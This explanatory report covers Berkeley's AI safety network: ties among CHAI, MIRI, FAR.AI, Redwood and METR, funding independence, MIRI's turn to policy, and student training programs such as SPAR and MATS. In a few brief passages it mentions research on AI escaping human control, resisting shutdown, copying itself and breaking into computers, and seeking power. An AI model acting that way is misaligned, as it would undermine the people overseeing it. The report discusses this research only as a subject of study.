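Most of these ties come from people moving from one organization to another. People who change jobs keep their ideas and friends but no longer answer to their old employer. Joint posts are a closer tie because one person has obligations to two organizations at once. Dragan has led safety work at Google DeepMind while keeping her Berkeley professorship. Steinhardt is a Berkeley professor and co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI models. Critch is a part-time researcher at CHAI and spends most of his time running Encultured AI.

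Mark Nitzberg, CHAI's executive director, advises FAR.AI. This is the clearest current tie between the university and one of the newer Berkeley nonprofits, though an adviser has no vote and may spend only a few hours a year on the role. FAR.AI's staff page lists its board as Gleave, Chan and Sawyer Bernath, who has been BERI's executive director. The newer *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit* also names Bri Treece as a board member.

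"Interpretability in the Wild", a 2022 paper from Redwood and UC Berkeley, has five authors, including Shlegeris and Steinhardt. Their co-authorship shows that they worked on the same project, but not that they shared an employer or that either organization had any say in the other's affairs.

It would be easy to conclude from these careers that CHAI mainly trains people for the nonprofits nearby. CHAI's own list of 22 alumni suggests otherwise. By the jobs it gives:

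- nine were at companies
- seven were at other universities
- five were at AI safety nonprofits (Gleave, Hendrycks, Chan, Vael Gates at FAR.AI, and Daniel Filan at MATS, a research training program)
- one had no clear current employer

Google, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together had six of those listed, more than all the nonprofits combined. One of them, Alex Turner, was a CHAI intern at the joint workshop in 2018. Even these counts don't give a reliable rate, because CHAI chose whom to list and some entries are old. Gates, for example, is not on FAR.AI's current staff page.

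### MIRI gives up on solving alignment in time

MIRI has changed more than any of the older organizations. In December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that the research program MIRI had started in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI began cutting back its alignment research around then, turned to communications and governance in 2023, and published its new strategy in January 2024.

MIRI's leaders gave two main reasons. They thought researchers, including their own, were making progress far too slowly to align smarter-than-human AI before someone built it. In an autumn 2023 poll of most MIRI researchers, the median guess was that human-level general AI was nine years away. MIRI's leaders also found the public more willing to listen than they had expected. ChatGPT had made the subject seem less remote, and an article by Yudkowsky in *Time*, calling for a worldwide stop to large training runs, was the magazine's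 most-read page for a week. When MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended a forum at the US Senate, the Senate's leader opened by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday was.

MIRI therefore began to press governments for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. If they would not agree to one yet, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the laws and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later. MIRI had earlier spent years studying how to make a machine accept being switched off.

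One MIRI staff member dissented in the announcement, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best. This person thought evidence aimed at scientific advisers, regulators and AI companies would achieve more in the next few years than a public campaign.

By December 2025 MIRI had two main teams, according to its appeal for donations (MIRI 2025). The communications team had about seven full-time employees, including Yudkowsky and Soares, and spent much of the year promoting their bestselling book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The technical governance team studies how a halt could work, for example whether governments could monitor the computer chips used to train advanced models. It has also drafted an international agreement. MIRI still supports a small amount of alignment research.

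The appeal, MIRI's first fundraiser in six years, sought $6 million. MIRI later reported receiving $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, about 57% of the target. It had expected to end 2025 with $10 million before any new donations. With the $3.4 million added, it would have had enough for about 20 months at its projected budget of $8 million a year, a little under the two years it aims for. The shortfall left it less room to hire. MIRI had warned donors that it did not know how many funders of its old research would pay for the new work.

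In 2026, following its new plan, MIRI started AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis about AI, and published a memo collecting Chinese statements in favor of international cooperation.

CHAI's postdocs include Ben Plaut, who studies how models handle unfamiliar inputs, and Michael Cohen. Cohen has identified conditions under which advanced planning agents would escape human control, designed idealized agents that would not, and worked on regulation to prevent human extinction.

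CHAI's founder, Russell, is closer to MIRI on policy than this suggests. He told a Senate hearing in July 2023 that regulators should be able to take a system off the market if it copied itself or broke into other computers. In October 2025 he signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support.

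Russell and MIRI both think that companies should not build superintelligence now, but they differ on how a ban might end. Russell wants developers to show that a system is safe, and CHAI is trying to find ways to build systems that can be shown to be safe. MIRI's Yudkowsky and Soares think people should not try to build superintelligence at their present level of intelligence, and would rather find ways to make humans smarter first.

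CFAR has been much less active than MIRI. In September 2025, after about five years of almost no activity, Anna Salamon announced CFAR's return with two trial workshops, one in California that November and one near Austin, Texas, the following January. CFAR has no known formal tie to the university.

### Shared donors and outside checks

Some of the harshest criticism of this close network has come from people inside it. Lightcone ran a shared office in Berkeley until March 2023. Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace of Lightcone explained on LessWrong that they closed it after coming to doubt whether making the network larger and better connected was good. The collapse of FTX had damaged Habryka's trust in the network, and he worried that people close to it had helped create the companies racing to build advanced AI. Their account is more credible because they were criticizing their own project. Lightcone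 then put its effort into Lighthaven, another gathering place a couple of miles away, so it evidently hadn't given up on bringing people together.

In its early years, Redwood had overlapping ties to Open Philanthropy, its main donor. Around 2023, one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives sat on Redwood's board. Many Open Philanthropy staff worked from Constellation, which Redwood then ran, and Open Philanthropy paid Redwood for the space.

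People also move between the grantmaker and the groups, and from one group to another. METR's technical staff include Ajeya Cotra, who used to work on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, and Ryan Greenblatt, previously at Redwood. Researchers who depend on the same few hundred people for jobs, grants and comments on their papers have some reason not to offend them, though none of this shows that anyone has softened a finding.

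A group with several donors can still depend mostly on one. FAR.AI announced more than $30 million in commitments for 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) and named five principal supporters. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* (2026), a third party's copy of grant records, lists a single grant of $28,675,000 from Coefficient, one of the five, in September 2025. If the copy is right and the grant is part of the total, the other four gave very little of it. Another of the five, the AI Safety Fund, is backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies.

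In September 2026, the worry about donors shifted to the AI companies themselves when Stan (2026) argued in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI was becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Stan was responding to Smith's interview with Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, about the money that stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI could release. One forecast put the new charitable assets at $370 billion. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give about $37 billion, though much would go to causes such as global health.

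The money for outside checks could run out if AI companies lose value, perhaps just when the companies are under the most pressure to cut corners. Separately, donors whose wealth depends on a company may not want its critics to succeed.

Neither danger applies to most of the money so far. Coefficient has given away about $7 billion, most of it from the fortune Dustin Moskovitz made as a co-founder of Facebook and shares with his wife, Cari Tuna. But Coefficient also holds investments in AI, as the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) shows, and the mix of funding may soon change. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO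 raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so it is too early to say how much will reach groups that examine Anthropic.

Berger said Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". His main defense was that groups like Redwood would not exist without philanthropy, since governments move slowly and companies should not regulate themselves. That is a good reason for someone to pay for outside checks, but it isn't evidence that a group would publish something that badly hurt its donors.

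METR has the strictest funding policy. It takes no money from AI companies, and Coefficient is not among the donors it names. Barnes once wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as these excluded senior decision-makers and stayed below half its funding. METR now refuses all donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Refusing this money makes it harder to compete with those companies for researchers, since they can pay far more. METR also still relies on them for access to their models and large amounts of free use, both of which a company could withdraw if it disliked METR's findings.

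The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) made a broader political attack. It described a loop in which companies commission evaluations, safety groups publicize alarming incidents, donors subsidize journalists to cover them, and the resulting fear gives the evaluators more power. The article is openly partisan, and some of it concerns the immigration views of METR's chief executive, which have no bearing on whether METR's tests are accurate. Its charge that safety groups would gain influence from the rules they recommend is fair, but the same charge applies to almost any profession that inspects others, including accounting.

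Defenders of the network can point to its public disagreements. MIRI wants governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, while FAR.AI helps companies test and deploy their models more safely. MIRI also published a dissent by one of its own employees. These serious differences over what to do make it hard to argue that shared donors have imposed a common line. The groups differ much less on whether advanced AI could escape human control with terrible results, and few people in their offices are paid to argue against that view.

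The case for physical closeness is more practical. Researchers who share an office can sort out a confusing result over lunch or find a collaborator without arranging a call. MIRI's week-long workshop in 2012 produced a result that the four participants might have taken much longer to reach by email. FAR.AI calls its space "a hub for AI safety innovation", but it hasn't published figures on how many projects began there. Sharing an office plausibly speeds up research, but the evidence so far is anecdotal, as is the evidence that it makes people think alike.

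## Student groups, courses and research training at Berkeley

The Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students (BASIS) started a reading group in autumn 2022, six years after MIRI ran an evening seminar to find recruits among graduate students. By the following spring, BASIS also had a student-taught course and a research program. Open Philanthropy gave $227,000 to support the group, according to Good Ventures. The money went to the university, as CHAI's founding grant had. Open Philanthropy classed the grant as "capacity building", its term for bringing people and organizations into a field.

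### What newcomers read

BASIS runs a policy fellowship for students who want to work on AI laws and standards. BASIS adapted the draft syllabus from one at Harvard and added material of its own, including articles from 2025. It begins as follows:

- Week 0 introduces the field. Students don't have to read anything, but the syllabus lists two articles on what AI safety is and how it differs from AI security.
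- Week 1 covers how machine learning works and why it keeps improving, in just under an hour of material. Students watch part of a video on neural networks and read about the "AI triad" of data, algorithms and computing power, which Ben Buchanan proposed as a guide for national security policy. Two short articles on the speed of progress follow, one of them arguing that it is unlikely to slow down.
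- Week 2 is about the dangers. Students read parts of "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks", by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, on malicious use and on AI systems that seek power. The other texts are "Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems", "The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" and an international scientific report from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

The four items for week 1 are the same, in the same order, as those on the syllabus of AISST, the Harvard group. Week 2 has more ties to Berkeley, since three of its four texts have an author who was a doctoral student there. Hendrycks did his doctorate at Berkeley, and *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) lists two CHAI students, Micah Carroll as an author of the "Harms" paper and Lawrence Chan as an author of the "Alignment Problem" paper.

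This partly supports the worry that student groups steer newcomers towards one outlook. None of the main readings for these weeks argues that catastrophic risks are remote, and a student who knew nothing else about the subject might not realize that many AI researchers think so. But BASIS is open about wanting to recruit. Its organizers wrote in *Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR)* that a primary goal of university alignment groups is "to produce counterfactual alignment researchers", meaning people who would not otherwise have entered the field. A campus club may reasonably argue for its cause, and students can leave whenever they like. The worry is more serious when students must take the club's course to get something else they want, as they had to in BASIS's research program.

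### How a Berkeley student program became SPAR

BASIS ran the first Berkeley round of the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) in spring 2023. Twelve researchers from organizations such as CHAI, FAR.AI, Redwood Research and Anthropic proposed projects and chose their students, often after an interview. Russell was the faculty adviser, so Berkeley participants could earn research credit.

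Participants who had not already studied AI safety in some depth had to take BASIS's DeCal, a student-led Berkeley course. The organizers required it because their reading group was only a few months old and they didn't want to limit the program to people who already knew the subject. They also thought the course had made their members much stronger technically. These reasons don't establish whether the preparation was balanced.

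Berkeley students started the current program, but they took its name and much of its design from a similar one run by Stanford AI Alignment, a student group. Their account of the first round describes several problems. They began planning about a month before the semester, and one of them had expected three to five projects. One person did most of the work. They had not applied for funding, so they couldn't immediately reimburse students for computing costs. They also left the mentors alone during the semester, so they had trouble noticing when a project went off track.

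In SPAR's first round, mentors saw applications from Berkeley students before the others. They accepted 17 of 34 applicants from Berkeley and 21 of 62 from elsewhere, but the gap may reflect this head start more than any difference in ability. For the next round, the organizers worked with the clubs at Stanford and Georgia Tech to open SPAR to students at other universities on equal terms.

By its fifth round, SPAR had left the student group. *Introducing Kairos* announced that Kairos, a new nonprofit that trains people for careers in AI safety, would take it over. SPAR is now remote, and as of 2026 participants typically work 5 to 20 hours a week for three months, according to *Head of SPAR*, a Kairos job advertisement.

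| | Spring 2023 | 2026, per round |
|---|---|---|
| Mentors | 12 | More than 130 |
| Participants | 38 | More than 400 |
| Applicants | 96 | More than 2,000 |
| Share accepted | 40% | About 20% |

SPAR still has about three participants per mentor, but it covers a broader range of subjects. *SPAR Spring 2026* offered projects in governance, security and, for the first time, biosecurity. Kairos also supports student groups like the one SPAR came from, and says it has helped their number grow from a few dozen to nearly 100, with more than $1.4 million in funding.

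BASIS continued to run smaller projects of its own and planned five for autumn 2024, according to its *Fall 2024 Projects* (2024). Students applied through BASIS, which decided which applications to forward to each project's mentor, and the mentor made the final choice. Most projects needed at least eight to ten hours a week on top of classes, so BASIS planned to send each student's application to no more than two mentors.

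### Courses for credit

Faculty have also taught the subject for credit. In spring 2020 Russell taught a graduate course with professors of economics and philosophy. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2020) describes it as mainly about making decisions on behalf of many people. CHAI's basic model has one person and one robot. A machine that serves two people who want different things has to weigh their wishes against each other, a problem philosophers and economists have argued about for much longer than computer scientists have.

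The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain conditions of rationality, a group's choices must maximize a weighted sum of its members' utilities. His theorem assumed that the members agreed on the probabilities of different outcomes. CHAI researchers extended it to people with different beliefs, which matters for a machine that serves people from different cultures.

A later course, "Understanding LLMs: Foundations and Safety", covered large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. One of its teachers made the lecture videos public in *UC Berkeley course on LLMs and ML safety*.

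In spring 2026 Will Fithian, a statistician, Wes Holliday, a philosopher, and Sean Richardson, a doctoral student in statistics, organized a graduate reading group on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model. A limited number of students could take it for two units as Statistics 298, which required regular attendance, participation and a group project. The group read one or two papers a week, and a member opened each meeting with a 45-minute presentation. UC Berkeley's *AI Interpretability* (2026) divides the 15 weeks into three parts:

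- Weeks 1 to 4 asked what interpretability is for and which questions it can answer.
- Weeks 5 to 13 covered methods for studying real models, and what those methods can show about cause and effect.
- Weeks 14 and 15 asked when interpretability works and how much it can do to reduce the risks of AI.

Fithian and Holliday also organize Berkeley AI Risk, a group of faculty and students with a speaker series and a reading group. It lists more than 40 departments, schools and centers with scholars concerned about AI risk, including law, music and the study of ancient Greece and Rome. Its main questions include how to prevent rising inequality if human labor loses its value, and whether people could choose not to build autonomous, generally intelligent AI, as they have chosen not to clone humans. A student who finds BASIS's reading list too narrow can meet a wider range of scholars on campus,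 though most of them are probably worried about AI too.

### The AI Policy Hub

The AI Policy Hub trained graduate students from various disciplines to develop policy on AI. CLTC and CITRIS Tech Policy, another group at the university, launched it in 2022 with support from the Future of Life Institute. According to CITRIS's *Celebrating scholarship from the AI Policy Hub*, the program had 11 faculty advisers and three cohorts of six fellows. It was much smaller than SPAR, but each fellow could expect far more attention from a professor.

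Carroll, the CHAI student, was in the first cohort. He planned to turn research on recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media, into information policymakers could use. CHAI offered a separate policy internship in 2024 with a similar purpose. It wanted interns to translate policy goals into technical requirements, and technical concerns into policy (CHAI, 2024).

### CHAI's meetings and internship

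CHAI has held weekly research meetings for Berkeley graduate students since its early years. Around 2017, CHAI's *Spotlights* profiled students including Daniel Filan and Vael Gates. Filan was comparing alignment to writing a contract, since an employer and a programmer both have to get someone or something else to act in their interest. Gates, a neuroscience student, was helping to run a study that asked people to settle conflicts between several others' preferences. The study was meant to show what people consider fair, so that researchers could use this as a baseline for judging a future AI system.

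Smitha Milli worked on "Should Robots be Obedient?" as a Berkeley undergraduate and then stayed for a doctorate. Apart from a summer at OpenAI, she trained as an alignment researcher at Berkeley.

The CHAI internship also takes people from outside the university. Applicants need a background in mathematics and computer science. Research experience in machine learning helps but is not required. CHAI has invited applications from undergraduates, graduate students and working software engineers. One year, according to *CHAI internship applications are open*, staff first looked at things like grades, experience and motivation. Those who passed took an online programming test, and CHAI interviewed the ones who did well.

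Each intern works on a research project with a mentor and can attend CHAI's weekly seminars and annual workshop. Open Philanthropy's $500,000 grant through BERI helped pay for the internships. According to *CHAI 2026 Internship Opportunities*, most projects lead to a workshop paper with the intern as first author. Workshop papers are usually shorter and easier to publish than full conference papers, so they suit a first project but are only modest evidence of research ability.

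It isn't clear how many interns CHAI has had in total. Five attended the joint workshop with MIRI in 2018, and CHAI had seven mentors for a later round, so the yearly intake is probably small. Some interns have published more than workshop papers. Chan, one of the five, was first author of "The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit", with co-authors including Dragan and Hadfield-Menell. The paper is about how a robot can help people who are still finding out what they like, and it appeared at a leading conference on human-robot interaction in 2019. Given the timing, it may have come out of his internship.

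CHAI's student researchers published 32 papers in the year to April 2023, but that figure doesn't separate interns from doctoral students.

### MATS and the Astra Fellowship

Students who want to do research full-time often have to look beyond the campus. The best-known program is MATS, which began as a collaboration between BERI and the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. When MATS was a two-month program, Open Philanthropy gave BERI three grants totaling $195,000 for it. Constellation's Astra Fellowship is newer, and *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (cleverhack, 2026), a guide for people trying to enter the field, gives the terms of both programs as of November 2026.

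| | MATS | Astra Fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Berkeley or London | Berkeley |
| Length | 12 weeks, with an optional extension of 6 to 12 months | Five months |
| Stipend | $1,250 a week, or $15,000 in all | $8,400 a month, or $42,000 in all |
| Next cohort | January 19, 2027 (applications closed in September) | Not announced; people can register their interest |

Astra pays roughly 50% more per month than MATS, but MATS provides housing in Berkeley, which narrows the difference. MATS also gives each participant $2,000 a week for computing.

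Both programs help participants move on to further work. When Constellation advertised the second Astra Fellowship in September 2025, it promised fellows dedicated support in finding jobs or starting projects, according to USC Viterbi's *Berkeley Constellation Astra Fellowship Opportunity* (2025). MATS has added a residency of 6 to 24 months, paying $155,000 to $285,000 a year, for researchers with their own plans.

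By one estimate that cleverhack repeats, the selective full-time programs accept 3% to 10% of applicants, and Anthropic's fellowship, which had more than 2,000 applications, accepts about 1.6%. Students who have already done a project with BASIS or CHAI can show it to a selection committee, so the part-time programs may matter most as a way into the full-time ones.

### Whether the training produces more researchers

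Kairos writes that SPAR "shapes who becomes an AI safety researcher and what they work on", and cleverhack notes that MATS often leads to jobs at AI companies. Both may well be true, but a high placement rate would not show that a program caused the placements. People apply because they already want this kind of work, and the programs choose those with the best prospects, so many would have found a job in the field anyway.

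If 70 of 100 fellows were working in AI safety a year later, and so were 50 of every 100 applicants who narrowly missed a place, the program would have made the difference for about 20 fellows. That estimate could be too low or too high. Some of the 50 may have trained in a rival program, in which case the comparison would understate the value of training in general. If employers have a fixed number of openings, some of the 20 will have taken jobs that other candidates would have got, so the program would have changed who was hired more than how many people were hired.

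A program can still be useful if it mainly identifies good researchers. SPAR's founders hoped that projects would let students test whether research suited them and show others what they could do. A reader commenting on their account cautioned that such evaluations are noisy, and that a bad result should not count for much because good results are probably more reliable. A student's project may be weak because the mentor was busy or the idea was bad.

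SPAR is now large enough for Kairos to test its effect. With more than 2,000 applicants for some 400 places, mentors must turn away many people who are about as good as those they accept. Kairos could choose among these borderline applicants by lottery, then ask both those accepted and those rejected what they are doing a year or two later. This would take little work beyond the follow-up, and it would show whether SPAR produces the "counterfactual" researchers that BASIS's organizers said they wanted.
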